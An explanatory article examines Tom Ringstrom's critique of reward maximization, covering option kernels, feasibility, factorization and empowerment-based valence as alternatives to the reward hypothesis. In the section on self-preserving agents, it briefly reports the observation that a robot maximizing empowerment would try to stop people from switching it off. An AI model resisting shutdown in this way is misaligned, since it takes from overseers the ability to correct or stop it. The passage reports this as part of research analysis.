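# Tom Ringstrom's critique of the reward hypothesis and "Reward is Enough"

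## The two claims that Ringstrom disputes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximizing reward over time. Silver, Singh and colleagues later proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximizing reward in a sufficiently rich world is enough to account for intelligence. Tom Ringstrom, a computer scientist who works on planning and motivation, rejects reward maximization as a theory of agency and has spent several years developing a replacement that does not use reward.

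The dispute involves three separate questions: whether reward can express any goal, whether a method built on reward can solve the resulting problem efficiently, and whether reward explains why anything matters to an agent. Answering the first does not settle the other two. For example, a programmer can express the goal of winning at chess in one line, as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but that line does not show how to find a good move or explain why anybody should care about winning.

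### Rewards, values and options

A thirsty animal is in a burrow, two steps from a lake. The standard model of its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states (burrow, path, lake), actions (walk or wait), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In this example, a step succeeds four times in five and otherwise leaves the animal where it was. Reaching the lake brings a reward of 1, and everything else brings 0. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the animal got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

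Water now is usually better than water later, so modellers discount: they multiply a reward by a factor between 0 and 1, written γ, for every step of delay after the first. With γ at 0.9, water that arrives on the second step counts for 0.9 instead of 1. The value function gives the expected discounted total of future reward from each state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, write the best achievable value of a state s as

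V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

This is a Bellman equation. It defines the value of a state as the expected immediate reward, r(s, a), plus the discounted value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities p, for the action a that makes this sum largest. If the episode ends at the lake, the value of walking from the path is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V*(path), so V*(path) is about 0.98. The same calculation one step back gives a V*(burrow) of about 0.86. That value depends on the delay, the risk of a failed step, and the modeller's decision to score water as 1.

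An agent that has the optimal value function can act optimally by taking the action in each state that maximizes expected return. Planning in this literature therefore means using a model of the environment to compute value functions and improve policies with them, a practice that Ringstrom wants to change.

People plan journeys in larger steps than single muscle movements, and the main contribution of the 1999 paper was to bring such larger units of behaviour into the same mathematics. An option is a policy together with a rule for when it stops and, in the original definition, a set of states in which it may start. Sutton and his co-authors give the example of opening a door. The policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, the option stops when the door is open, and it is available only where there is a door. For the thirsty animal, "go to the lake" would be an option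 that stops at the water's edge. A single action is an option that lasts one step, and two options in a row make a new option, so an agent can choose among options much as it chooses among actions.

Ringstrom builds directly on the work of Sutton, Precup and Singh, who also wrote *Reward is enough* with David Silver. He keeps their states, transition probabilities and options. He also keeps Bellman equations, but uses them to compute something other than expected reward.

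### The reward hypothesis

Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report on a conference session with Sutton at the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto. In his words, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." of the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

In the reward hypothesis, "scalar" means a single number, so for an animal that wants water and fears lions, the reward has to reflect how much risk of a lion a drink is worth. The animal is described as maximizing the cumulative sum, which is the total reward over time, and the expectation averages that total over chance outcomes. "Well thought of" is looser, because an animal can fit the description without containing anything that tallies reward.

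The word "received" matters most here because Silver and colleagues place the source of reward outside the agent. In their formal set-up, the agent is only the part that makes decisions, and everything else, including the agent's own body, belongs to the environment. The environment emits reward as a special observation at every step. Under this definition, the animal's thirst lies outside the agent, and so does whatever makes a drink worth 1.

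The hypothesis is about what reward can express, not how hard it is to find a good policy. It is appealing because one number can express so much. Silver and colleagues mention weighted combinations of several objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. A human judge can also supply the reward, which covers vague goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" sort. Whether reward can express every goal is a mathematical question, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) answers it with a set of conditions that goals must meet. Others share Ringstrom's view that the field takes the hypothesis too much for granted. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three assumptions that have shaped modern research.

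### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their hypothesis with Sutton's. They assume that rewards can express a wide variety of goals and ask what abilities emerge when an agent pursues just one of them. They argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be seen as "subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent perceives, remembers and plans because doing so helps it collect more reward in its environment.

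Researchers have mostly studied abilities one at a time, each with its own goal, such as recognizing objects for perception, parsing sentences for language, or finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues propose that a single goal can require all of them. Their main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down over its life, it must tell good nuts from bad, decide where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot with cleanliness as its reward needs a different mix of abilities, which might include predicting a mess from a conversation and encouraging small children to be less messy.

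"Reward is Enough" argues that the natural world is so complicated that an agent can't collect much reward in it without abilities such as perception, memory and planning. An agent that maximizes reward there must therefore have those abilities, and the choice of reward hardly matters. For example, an agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected would have reason to learn about tides, to persuade people to help, to quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually perhaps to found a pebble-collecting corporation.

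This claim is hard to fault as far as it goes, since behaviour that truly maximizes reward includes by definition whatever the environment requires. "Reward is Enough" acknowledges that it would be empty to claim only that any behaviour can in theory be produced by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance with one point per grammatical sentence. It makes the stronger claim that an agent would learn grammar by pursuing rewards that have nothing to do with grammar. It also argues that this explains more than a separate goal for each ability does, because it accounts for why an animal can tell a crocodile from a log (to avoid being eaten) and how the animal's abilities come to work together.

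The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier work on Go had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero had one reward, which was 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory. The result is striking, but Go has fixed and fully known rules. "Reward is Enough" concedes that such examples are far narrower than the environments that animals face, so applying the result to the natural world is still an extrapolation.

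The explanatory hypothesis does not specify how to build a good reward maximizer, which may depend on "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". "Reward is Enough" separately conjectures that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice become generally intelligent when placed in a complex environment. Sutton accepted roughly this reading in an interview with AIhub, replying that it was "not unfair" when asked whether the idea was that an agent trying to maximize reward in some general context would become generally intelligent. The conjecture could be false even if the explanatory hypothesis is true. For example, a squirrel's abilities might all serve its reward, even if no learner starting from little could acquire them in any reasonable time.

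"Reward is Enough" gives no guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a learner needs, and it grants that one can construct environments in which learning fails. It also doesn't assume that the agent starts as a blank slate, since a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. The questions and answers near the end of the paper address the concern that a reward signal carries too little information to learn from. The paper replies that the agent has plenty of other information to use, because it can predict its observations, build a model of the environment and plan with it, or watch what other agents do. A planner with an elaborate world-model is therefore consistent with the paper's view, as long as the planning serves reward. The paper acknowledges that efficient learning in complex environments is a serious difficulty and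 states a preference for tackling it directly.

"Reward is Enough" says little about where reward comes from. A reinforcement learning problem includes its reward signal from the start. For animals, the paper suggests reproductive success as one possible signal, and adds that an animal may learn from an internal reward that promotes it.

McGill University lecture slides based on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, present the hypothesis as a thought experiment and suggest a milder slogan, "Interaction + Goals are enough". Ringstrom could accept most of that, since his agents interact with a world and have goals. He objects to the further step of turning the goals into a stream of numbers.

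### Ringstrom's alternative

Ringstrom studied genetics before turning to computer science. On his website, he says his work aims to explain where the flexibility of animal intelligence comes from. He lists two research areas there. The first is planning over long periods while keeping track of many changing quantities, such as hunger and thirst. The second is intrinsic motivation, by which he means goals and incentives that nobody has explicitly given to the agent. In his PhD dissertation, he argues that both areas benefit from dropping reward maximization.

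The public argument began on 20 November 2022 with Ringstrom's *Reward is not Necessary*, whose title reads as a retort to Silver and colleagues. He revised the paper three times, most recently on 14 November 2023. It describes an agent with a simple physiology that can enter a state it never leaves, in effect death, if it fails to form and carry out the right plans. The agent has no reward signal. It selects goals by how much they would increase its empowerment, a measure of its control over its later states. It therefore tends to avoid dying, because death would end that control. Ringstrom offers this as a proof of principle that a flexible, self-preserving agent does not need reward.

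An Alignment Forum post that shares the title of Ringstrom's paper, *Reward is not Necessary*, recommended the paper to people in AI safety as a refutation of the idea that expected utility maximization is the "limit" of agency. (To maximize expected utility is to choose whatever has the best average outcome on a single scale of preference.) That claim seems too strong. Ringstrom's agent doesn't receive a reward signal, but it still looks for the plan that scores highest on one scale, gain in empowerment.

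In *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, a short paper for a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, Ringstrom applied the argument to agents that keep generating new goals throughout their lives. He argued that reward maximization is insufficient for such agents because the control problems are too complex.

Ringstrom's fullest statement of his position is *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, published in June 2025 with Paul Schrater of the University of Minnesota. Their running example is a honey badger that has to collect several items and bring them to a friend without dying of thirst on the way. They compute an option kernel instead of a value function. The kernel is a table of the probabilities of where and when an option will end, in success or in failure.

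In this paper, Ringstrom and Schrater criticize Sutton's reward hypothesis more strongly than the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They quote Sutton's hypothesis and reason that, if it is right, a Bellman equation for reward ought to yield solutions even to a video game as intricate as *The Legend of Zelda*, given an ideal model of the game. They know of no way to break up a value function that works at that scale, and they call the reward hypothesis "a barrier to progress in this domain". Their inference is open to challenge because Sutton's wording covers only what reward can express, not what a reward-based method can solve. On the reward-is-enough hypothesis, they allow that reward maximization could in principle lead an agent to develop the structures they recommend, but they doubt that it is sufficient as a normative theory, an account of why some outcomes are worth pursuing.

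Ringstrom repeated the case in a December 2025 talk, which SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 6* (2025) summarizes. On planning, he objects that a value function is a mere "scorecard" that reduces where and when a plan will succeed or fail to one number. He argues that this prevents the agent from combining short plans into long ones in a world with many things to track. On value, he objects that the agent receives reward ready-made, so a theory built on reward cannot explain why anything matters to the agent.

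## Why Ringstrom says value functions fail at long-range planning

Stoffel, a honey badger, is famous for escaping from his enclosure. Ringstrom used him in the December 2025 talk, as SensorimotorAI reports, to illustrate an agent that reasons through a series of goals without a reward for every step. In the 2025 paper, Ringstrom and Schrater argue that value functions are the wrong tool for such an agent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

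1. A flexible agent needs plans that it can join end to end, parts that it can reuse in new tasks, and predictions that name events, such as "reached the lake" or "died of thirst".
2. A value function adds expected rewards and penalties into one number per state, which loses what will happen, where and when.
3. In a large problem with sparse rewards (rewards that come only at a few goals), nobody knows how to compute a value function for each part and add these up to the true value of the whole.
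4. Reward maximization is therefore the wrong foundation for long-range planning.

Ringstrom's claims about value functions are fairly sound. His conclusion about reward maximization doesn't follow from them, because an agent can pursue reward without relying only on value functions to plan.

### What one number leaves out

Suppose the thirsty animal can take a long path that always reaches water on the eighth step, or a shortcut that reaches water on the second step with probability 0.531 and otherwise never does. Water has a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward on the long path is discounted seven times, so the path's value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. The shortcut's value is 0.531 × 0.9, which is also about 0.478. If the animal will die of thirst on the fifth step, the long path is useless and the shortcut still works about half the time, but the two values are about the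 same.

The long path would have a value of 0 if the model included thirst, as a defender of reward could point out, but Ringstrom is concerned with reuse. An animal may learn its routes when it isn't thirsty and need them when it is. It can't correct the old value for a new deadline, because it can't tell from 0.478 how much of the loss comes from delay and how much from risk. With a table of arrival times, it could ignore every entry after the fifth step.

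Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge one case in which an ordinary value function keeps all this information. If actions never fail and every step has the same cost, the total cost divided by the cost per step is the number of steps to the goal, and an infinite cost means that the goal cannot be reached. The costs of successive legs also add up. When outcomes are random, a single expected cost no longer determines whether or when the agent will reach the goal.

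Researchers who want more reusable predictions often use the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a given policy, it records how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying this table by a list of rewards gives the value function, so the agent can quickly revalue the same policy when rewards change. Ringstrom and Schrater object that the table mixes delay with probability, doesn't distinguish success from failure, and can't be chained with another such table to produce a third. An animal planning what to do after it reaches the lake needs to know when it will arrive, and expected visits to the places along the way help little with that.

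### Feasibility and the option kernel

Ringstrom and Schrater replace the reward function with two functions that output probabilities. The goal function f_g(x, a) is the probability that action a in state x achieves the goal. The constraint function f_c(x, a) is the probability that the same action does not violate a constraint.

Multiplying them gives f₁ = f_g f_c, the probability of succeeding now without a violation. The probability that neither happens and the agent carries on is f₂ = (1 − f_g) f_c. Feasibility, written κ, is the probability of reaching the goal without first violating a constraint. The best achievable feasibility satisfies

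κ*(x) = maxₐ [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) κ*(x′) ]

where P(x′ | x, a) is the probability of moving to state x′. In words, it is the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of carrying on times the chance of succeeding later, under the best action.

Suppose a lion waits outside the animal's burrow and catches it on one in ten attempts to leave. As before, a step succeeds four times in five. The path beyond is safe and the animal can keep trying until it reaches the water, so feasibility there is 1. From the burrow, feasibility is κ = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × κ), which gives about 0.88. Delay doesn't lower this number. When several actions are equally feasible, a second equation selects the one with the shortest expected time to success.

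Ringstrom and Schrater solve these equations by setting every feasibility to 0 and updating the values repeatedly until they stop changing. Starting at 0 matters because a state with no route to the goal could otherwise keep a positive initial value and look feasible when it isn't.

Two more equations define the option kernel, one for successes and one for failures. These and the equations for feasibility and policy are called the Option Kernel Bellman Equations. For the option "leave the burrow", the kernel gives a 0.72 chance of success after one step (0.9 × 0.8), about 0.13 after two steps, and smaller chances after that. It also gives a 0.1 chance of capture on the first attempt and 0.018 on the second. The success probabilities add up to the feasibility of 0.88, and all the entries add up to 1.

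The kernel for one option can feed into the kernel for the next. To find the probability that two options in a row end in state x″ after t steps, the planner adds up every way of dividing the time between them:

η₁₂(x″, t | x) = Σ over x′ and t′ of η₂(x″, t − t′ | x′) × η₁(x′, t′ | x)

Here η₁ and η₂ are the two kernels, and x′ and t′ are the state and time at which the first option ends. Suppose the second option is "walk from the path to the lake", which takes one step with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.16. The animal reaches the lake in exactly three steps if it slips once, during either the first option (0.13 × 0.8) or the second (0.72 × 0.16), so the total probability is about 0.22. Composing the two kernels gives another option kernel, which the planner can extend with a third option without recomputing the first two.

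Reward-based planners can do something similar. Nine years before "Reward is Enough", its lead author, David Silver, worked on this problem with Ciosek. Their 2012 paper, *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, describes each option by its expected reward from each state, R, and a table P of discounted probabilities of where it ends. Doing option A and then option B gives an expected reward of R_A + P_A R_B and an outcome table P_A P_B. Their planner builds large options out of smaller ones and solves problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in a number of iterations that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while planning with single moves takes exponential time.

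Reward therefore doesn't prevent composition, as long as the planner also keeps a table of outcomes. The formula also shows why adding local values fails, because the planner has to weight the reward of option B by where option A is likely to end. But Silver and Ciosek fold the discount for an option's duration into P, the table of outcomes. P discounts for every step of an option, including the last, so the long path (0.9⁸) and the shortcut (0.531 × 0.9²) would both have an entry of about 0.43. Ringstrom and Schrater improve on this by keeping time separate from probability, which matters most when the agent has several things to track.

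### Planning for thirst and errands together

The honey badger in the 2025 paper has to track its position, its hydration and which items it has collected. If there are 100 squares, 20 levels of hydration and three items, each either collected or not, there are 100 × 20 × 8 = 16,000 joint states, and every further item doubles the number.

Ringstrom cites this growth as the problem with simply adding thirst to the state. Ringstrom and Schrater (2019) made the same point in *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation* with the example of a detective who must question two witnesses before they leave for work and then arrest two suspects before they flee the city. If the reward for an arrest depends on the earlier interviews, the state has to record which tasks the detective has finished. Four tasks have 16 possible records, and twenty have more than a million.

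The 2025 paper avoids computing over all the joint states by means of a factorization theorem. A badger walking to a tree gets thirstier at the same rate whichever way it goes, so the duration of the walk is enough to predict its hydration on arrival. If nothing cuts the option short, the joint kernel is

η(x_f, t_f | x) × Πₖ ρₖ(z_f,k | zₖ, t_f)

The first factor is the ordinary option kernel for position, with x_f and t_f as the final place and time. Each ρₖ is the probability that another system, such as hydration, goes from level zₖ to level z_f,k in that time if the agent does nothing special to it. If the badger might die of thirst on the way, the full theorem adds a term for when the first event happens. The planner can then solve one 100-square problem for each goal and combine the answers with small tables for the other systems.

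The theorem holds only if the goal and constraint functions split into separate parts for each system and an option's goal doesn't depend on something like hydration. The agent must also avoid triggering any unusual change in the other systems on the way to that goal. The planner enforces this by treating other goals as obstacles, so a badger heading for the honey can't pick up the flowers in passing.

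The planner divides the world into regions when the usual drift differs from place to place. In one example, an agent would overheat if it crossed a hot region directly, so it detours through a cold region and re-enters the hot one nearer its goal. The method should work best in worlds where most actions affect few things, and would save much less where everything constantly affects everything else.

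In the main demonstration, the badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend beyond a mountain pass. A sleeping bear guards the key to the pass, and the badger must get the key before collecting the honey or flowers because the smell of either would wake the bear. The badger also has to avoid fire and drink from a lake before it dies of thirst. Each move goes in the intended direction 95% of the time.

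The planner searches through sequences of options and discards those that break the rule about the key. In another branch of the search, the badger is certain to die of thirst. The best sequence succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. The planner can break those totals down by place and time, the kind of prediction Ringstrom wants from a plan. But the grid-world is small, and the badger starts with a complete and correct model of it. Ringstrom and Schrater consider a direct comparison with reward maximization tricky because, in their view, its Bellman equations can't solve these problems efficiently. They compare the theories instead.

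The search can also require a lot of computation. In another example, an agent earns $1 each time it picks up passengers at two hotels and takes them to the airport, and it needs $10 to enter a bar. With three basic options, earning just the first $10 takes 30 choices, which gives 3³⁰ possible sequences, or about 200 trillion. Adding the whole round trip as a fourth option shortens the search to ten choices and about a million sequences, though nothing guarantees that such shortcuts will solve every problem. The planner can also discard a branch early if the agent couldn't complete the errands even if it could do them in any order without walking anywhere. Ringstrom and Schrater admit that the search can still grow exponentially.

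They admit two further limits. Their agents are overly cautious, because any chance of a violation lowers feasibility. Time also matters only when choosing between equally feasible plans, so an agent would prefer a thousand-step route that is certain to work to a ten-step route that works 99.9% of the time, unless thirst or another deadline ruled out the long one. Discounted reward would favour the short route, so mixing delay with risk is sometimes useful.

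The other limit is that the order of the options is fixed in advance. Each option can correct for a slip, but the plan can't reorder the options in response to chance. For example, a badger that takes a long time to reach the key can't then decide to drink before it looks for the honey. Finding the best adaptable plans in a world with chance remains future work.

### Whether the argument counts against reward

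The feasibility equation is a Bellman equation for reward. It has the same form as the equation for V* in the previous section, with f₁ as the reward and f₂ in place of the discount factor. This is because an agent's probability of success equals its expected total reward if it receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches its goal, the episode ends there or at the first violation, and there is no discounting.

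This reading stays fairly close to the usual idea of reward. White (2016) had already let the discount vary from one transition to another in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, which Ringstrom and Schrater cite for their function f₂. In a finite world, a discount factor close enough to 1 also breaks ties between equally feasible plans in favor of the faster one, as their theory does. The badger's task is therefore no counterexample to Sutton's hypothesis. The new parts of the theory are the record of events and the factorization.

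The same goes for an example from the 2022 paper, in which Ringstrom considers a video game where a player can carry at most 999 coins. If the designer rewards every coin, total reward keeps rising after the wallet is full. Ringstrom instead makes the wallet's contents part of the state, so the limit applies automatically and the agent can plan to spend the money later. A defender of reward can also add the wallet to the state and reward only coins that fit, but this multiplies the number of states by 1,000. Ringstrom's agent has just as many joint states. Where it avoids the extra computation, the reason is factorization rather than the absence of reward.

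A reward maximizer could use the same factorization. Ringstrom and Schrater show that an option's ordinary value, up to its first reward, is easy to compute from its kernel by multiplying the probability of each possible ending by its reward and discount, then adding the results. An agent could plan with kernels and use reward to choose among the finished plans. They also describe the reverse approach, which starts with a reward-maximizing policy and runs it forward to find out when and where it reaches each goal. They object that this takes extra work, after which the planner no longer needs the value function. That is a good argument against relying on value functions for planning, but the agent in this example would still be maximizing reward.

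Ringstrom and Schrater's inference that *The Legend of Zelda* should be solvable if the reward hypothesis is right has the same problem. The game is solvable in principle, because a finite model of it that includes time and history in the state has an optimal value function. That function can't be computed in practice because there are far too many states. But Ringstrom and Schrater also call their own feasibility equation impractical when it covers every joint state. If intractability refuted the reward hypothesis, it would count equally against expressing goals as feasibility.

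Bowling and colleagues separate stating a goal from achieving it. They define goals before the environment's dynamics and leave the agent to find the right behaviour. The Zelda example is more persuasive as a complaint about research priorities, since researchers who take reward for granted may put too little work into other ways of planning. Even then, the lack of a known way to break up value functions doesn't prove that none exists. Ringstrom and Schrater cite several partial methods but reject them for placing narrow restrictions on the rewards or costs.

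Ringstrom and Schrater concede that reward maximization could in principle produce such structure, and they cite compositional structure that other researchers have found in trained recurrent networks. But they doubt that current architectures will find the full factorization this way, and suggest making it an explicit target when training a network's world-model. This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' view that how quickly and how far abilities emerge will depend partly on "inductive biases", the assumptions built into a learner. The disagreement about planning is therefore largely an empirical one about whether a network trained on reward will discover this kind of structure on its own or people will have to build it in.

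## Why Ringstrom says reward cannot explain what an agent values

The honey badger's planner can compute how to bring honey to a friend, but not whether doing so is worthwhile. Ringstrom and Schrater set the delivery as the goal themselves. A designer who uses reward does much the same by giving the delivery a score. Ringstrom objects to reward as a theory of value because a designer who assigns such a score declares something good without explaining why it is good for this agent.

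### What a reward function leaves unexplained

A reward function for the badger is already hard to write, because it must specify how much a drink is worth when the badger is half dehydrated, carries flowers and has no key, and do the same for thousands of other combinations. Ringstrom and Schrater point out that an agent may also discover new systems to control during its life, so the designer would have to score combinations that nobody has yet thought of. According to SensorimotorAI, Ringstrom described this as a problem of weighting in the closing session of the debate series, arguing that without something like empowerment, a theory ends up with competing values and no principled way to trade one against another.

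A badly chosen weight can lead to an agent's death. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives an example from active inference, a rival theory in which an agent minimizes a quantity called expected free energy. The modeller has to assign a penalty to being dead. If the penalty is 0, the agent in some settings ranks a nearly dead state above a well-fed one and starves itself. If it is 100, the agent survives and explores. A penalty of about 1,382 would match the one-in-a-million preference for death used elsewhere in the model, but the modeller would then have to justify that preference too.

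A defender of reward can answer part of this objection by pointing out that nobody needs to score every combination, because a planner can derive most values from a few rewards. If only drinking brings reward, a key to a well is worth a lot to an animal in a desert and very little to one beside a lake, and the value function will reflect that without further instructions. The weighting problem is therefore serious only for the things, perhaps few, that the designer must still choose to reward for their own sake.

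More fundamentally, Ringstrom objects that an agent can't interpret a reward that it merely receives. He and Schrater reserve the word "agent" for a system that can work out what a thing does for it, given how it is built, and can treat the answer as a reason to act. By this definition, a badger is an agent if it takes the key because the key would open the pass and so let it do more, but not if it takes the key because keys score +5. In the closing session, Ringstrom gave the example of a person who decides to move to a new city and start a new career, and argued that reinforcement learning cannot explain how anyone invents such a goal.

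Others made similar complaints before Ringstrom. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, take up Froese and Ziemke's (2009) argument that a designer can't give a machine's world meaning by supplying values from outside. In philosophy, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks in *Evidentialism about Reward* what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in people.

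The definition makes too sharp a distinction, though, because a reward maximizer with a good world-model can also trace the key's value to the water behind the door. It can't explain why the water itself is valuable, so Ringstrom needs to show that his own agent can.

### Empowerment and the value of a key

Ringstrom's agent then considers what the water would let it do. He measures this with empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no wine to open, just as they would rather be rich than poor or free than imprisoned. In each case, the state they prefer leaves them prepared for more situations.

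For an agent in state s, empowerment over n actions is

𝔈ₙ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

Here A is the sequence of n actions, S′ is the state where it ends, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is an onlooker's uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the onlooker knows the actions. The difference, called mutual information and written I, measures how much the agent's choice of actions determines the final state. The formula takes the maximum over the probabilities with which the agent might choose each sequence, which makes the result a channel capacity. These probabilities are used only to measure how much the agent could control, and the agent doesn't have to follow them when it acts.

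In a deterministic world, the second entropy is 0 and the first is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. An animal that can reach four places has 2 bits of empowerment, and a key that opens a door to four more places would raise this to 3 bits. Noise lowers empowerment. If each of two actions leads to its intended place 80% of the time and to the other place otherwise, empowerment is about 0.28 bits instead of 1.

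Ringstrom defines valence as the change in empowerment, so the key's valence is

𝔈ₙ(s with the key) − 𝔈ₙ(s without the key) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

The valence of a plan is the empowerment the agent expects to have at the end of the plan, minus the empowerment it has now. The agent chooses the plan with the highest valence.

This makes value depend on the agent's situation without a list of scores. The same door would be worth only about 0.42 bits to an animal that could already reach 12 places. But the formula counts outcomes regardless of what they are, so four empty rooms behind the door are worth as much as four wells, unless the agent looks far enough ahead for thirst to reduce its options.

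Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation because five possible actions give about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps. Option kernels make longer horizons practical because each choice can cover a whole journey, and the agent can still predict how the journey will affect its hydration. Ringstrom and Schrater compared single moves with options in a grid-world with a locked door, using a horizon of three choices. The key raised empowerment only near the door when the choices were single moves, but across the whole grid when they were options. Without the key, the agent had only one task available, so its empowerment over options was 0.

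Goals and constraints seem to need justifying as much as rewards do. Ringstrom and Schrater raise this objection themselves, granting that moving from rewards to tasks appears to "trade one quandary for another". They answer that the kernels that predict whether a goal is feasible also let the agent calculate how achieving it would affect its empowerment. The candidate goals come from the world-model. Any combination of place and action that changes another system, such as drinking at the lake or picking up the key, becomes a possible goal, and the agent can then rank these goals by valence.

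The answer works well for lakes and keys but less well for the badger's friend. Ringstrom and Schrater stipulate that the badger should deliver honey and flowers, but they don't show that doing so would increase its control over anything.

### Avoiding death without a penalty

The self-preserving agent in Ringstrom's 2022 paper dies by entering a state it can never leave. Every action there has the same result, so its empowerment is 0. Because the agent can forecast its internal states, such as its water level, it can tell when a plan would end in death and choose another.

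Suppose the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. Drinking first would raise this to 3. Going straight for a distant key would raise it to 4 if the agent survives, but it has a 30% chance of dying of thirst. The expected empowerment is then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 bits, which is less than 3, so the agent drinks first. If the key led to 5 bits, the expected empowerment would be 3.5, and the agent would take the risk. The agent therefore values survival highly, but not above everything else.

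Earlier simulations suggest that the basic mechanism works, at least in small worlds. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes an agent in a world of blocks and lava. The agent measured its empowerment over 15 steps but looked only one step ahead when it chose an action. It kept out of the lava even though dying carried no penalty, and it picked up a block and used it to bridge the lava stream, because each of these actions gave it more options.

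Guckelsberger and Salge add that empowerment tracks death better than a single quantity such as energy does. A switched-off robot may still have a full battery, but it has no empowerment. They note that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. They also warn that maximizing empowerment doesn't by itself make an agent's existence precarious. The danger has to come from the agent's body or surroundings, and in the 2022 paper Ringstrom supplies it by designing a physiology that can fail. That seems fair, since describing what kills an animal doesn't involve judging what it should want.

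Reward can also produce self-preservation. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) shows that the problem of surviving in an environment reduces to reinforcement learning with a particular reward function. Ringstrom's agent is evidence that a designer can do without a reward for survival, but it doesn't settle whether a designer should avoid using one.

According to SensorimotorAI, Ringstrom used the example of a lost passport to illustrate valence in his December 2025 talk. He explains a traveller's panic at losing a passport as a sudden collapse in empowerment, because the traveller can no longer go on to the next country, attend an event there or return home. This explanation doesn't require a negative reward signal, and it fits the fact that the loss matters less to somebody who is at home and has months to replace the passport.

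It fits less well with differences between people who lose the same options. When the same borders close to two travellers, one whose wedding is tomorrow will panic more than one with nothing planned. Amitai Shenhav, a researcher at UC Berkeley, claims that people act because they expect to feel better or to avoid feeling worse, as Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) reports. On his account, a loss of control would matter because of the feelings the traveller expects from it.

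### Whether empowerment gain is reward under another name

Valence is a single number, like reward, and Ringstrom's agent maximizes its expected value. Valence can also be written as a sum of rewards. Suppose a plan passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and the agent receives a reward at each step equal to the change in its empowerment, 𝔈(sₜ₊₁) − 𝔈(sₜ). Adding these rewards cancels the intermediate terms and leaves 𝔈(s_T) − 𝔈(s₀), which is the plan's valence. An agent that maximizes expected valence therefore also maximizes the expected sum of a scalar signal, as in Sutton's hypothesis. If the agent's world-model changes as it learns, the model has to be part of the state, which is unwieldy but allowed.

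Ringstrom and Schrater reply that neither the option kernels nor the empowerment gain involves "received quantities". The agent derives both from its world-model. They add that the agent's gains accumulate in its structure and state, without a value function to record them.

The argument about what reward can express can't rest heavily on the word "received," because Silver and colleagues draw the boundary of the agent so tightly that its own body counts as environment. On that definition, a part of the agent's brain that calculated empowerment could lie outside the boundary and send in the result as reward. Massari, Biehl and Meeden (2021) built such a system for *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, giving a standard reinforcement learner an extra reward based on its control over its own sensors. In four grid-worlds where ordinary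 rewards were rare, the extra reward seemed to help about as much as a reward for curiosity did.

Other empowerment researchers use the terms "reward" and "utility", which Ringstrom avoids. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, call empowerment a "universal utility" that defines an intrinsic reward, and Salge and colleagues call it a "pseudo-utility". But they agree with Ringstrom that nobody has to specify a reward by hand, because empowerment follows from how the agent's actions affect the world.

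Ringstrom's distinction has some force here. A designer can choose any reward function, so saying that an animal maximizes reward leaves open what it wants. Empowerment is much more restrictive, because the world-model and horizon together determine the value of every key and lake. An observer could therefore predict what an animal will care about from its abilities. But the modeller still decides how far ahead the agent looks and which differences count as different outcomes. For example, a robot that could turn its shell any of 256 colours would gain 8 bits of empowerment from that ability alone if its world-model registered every shade.

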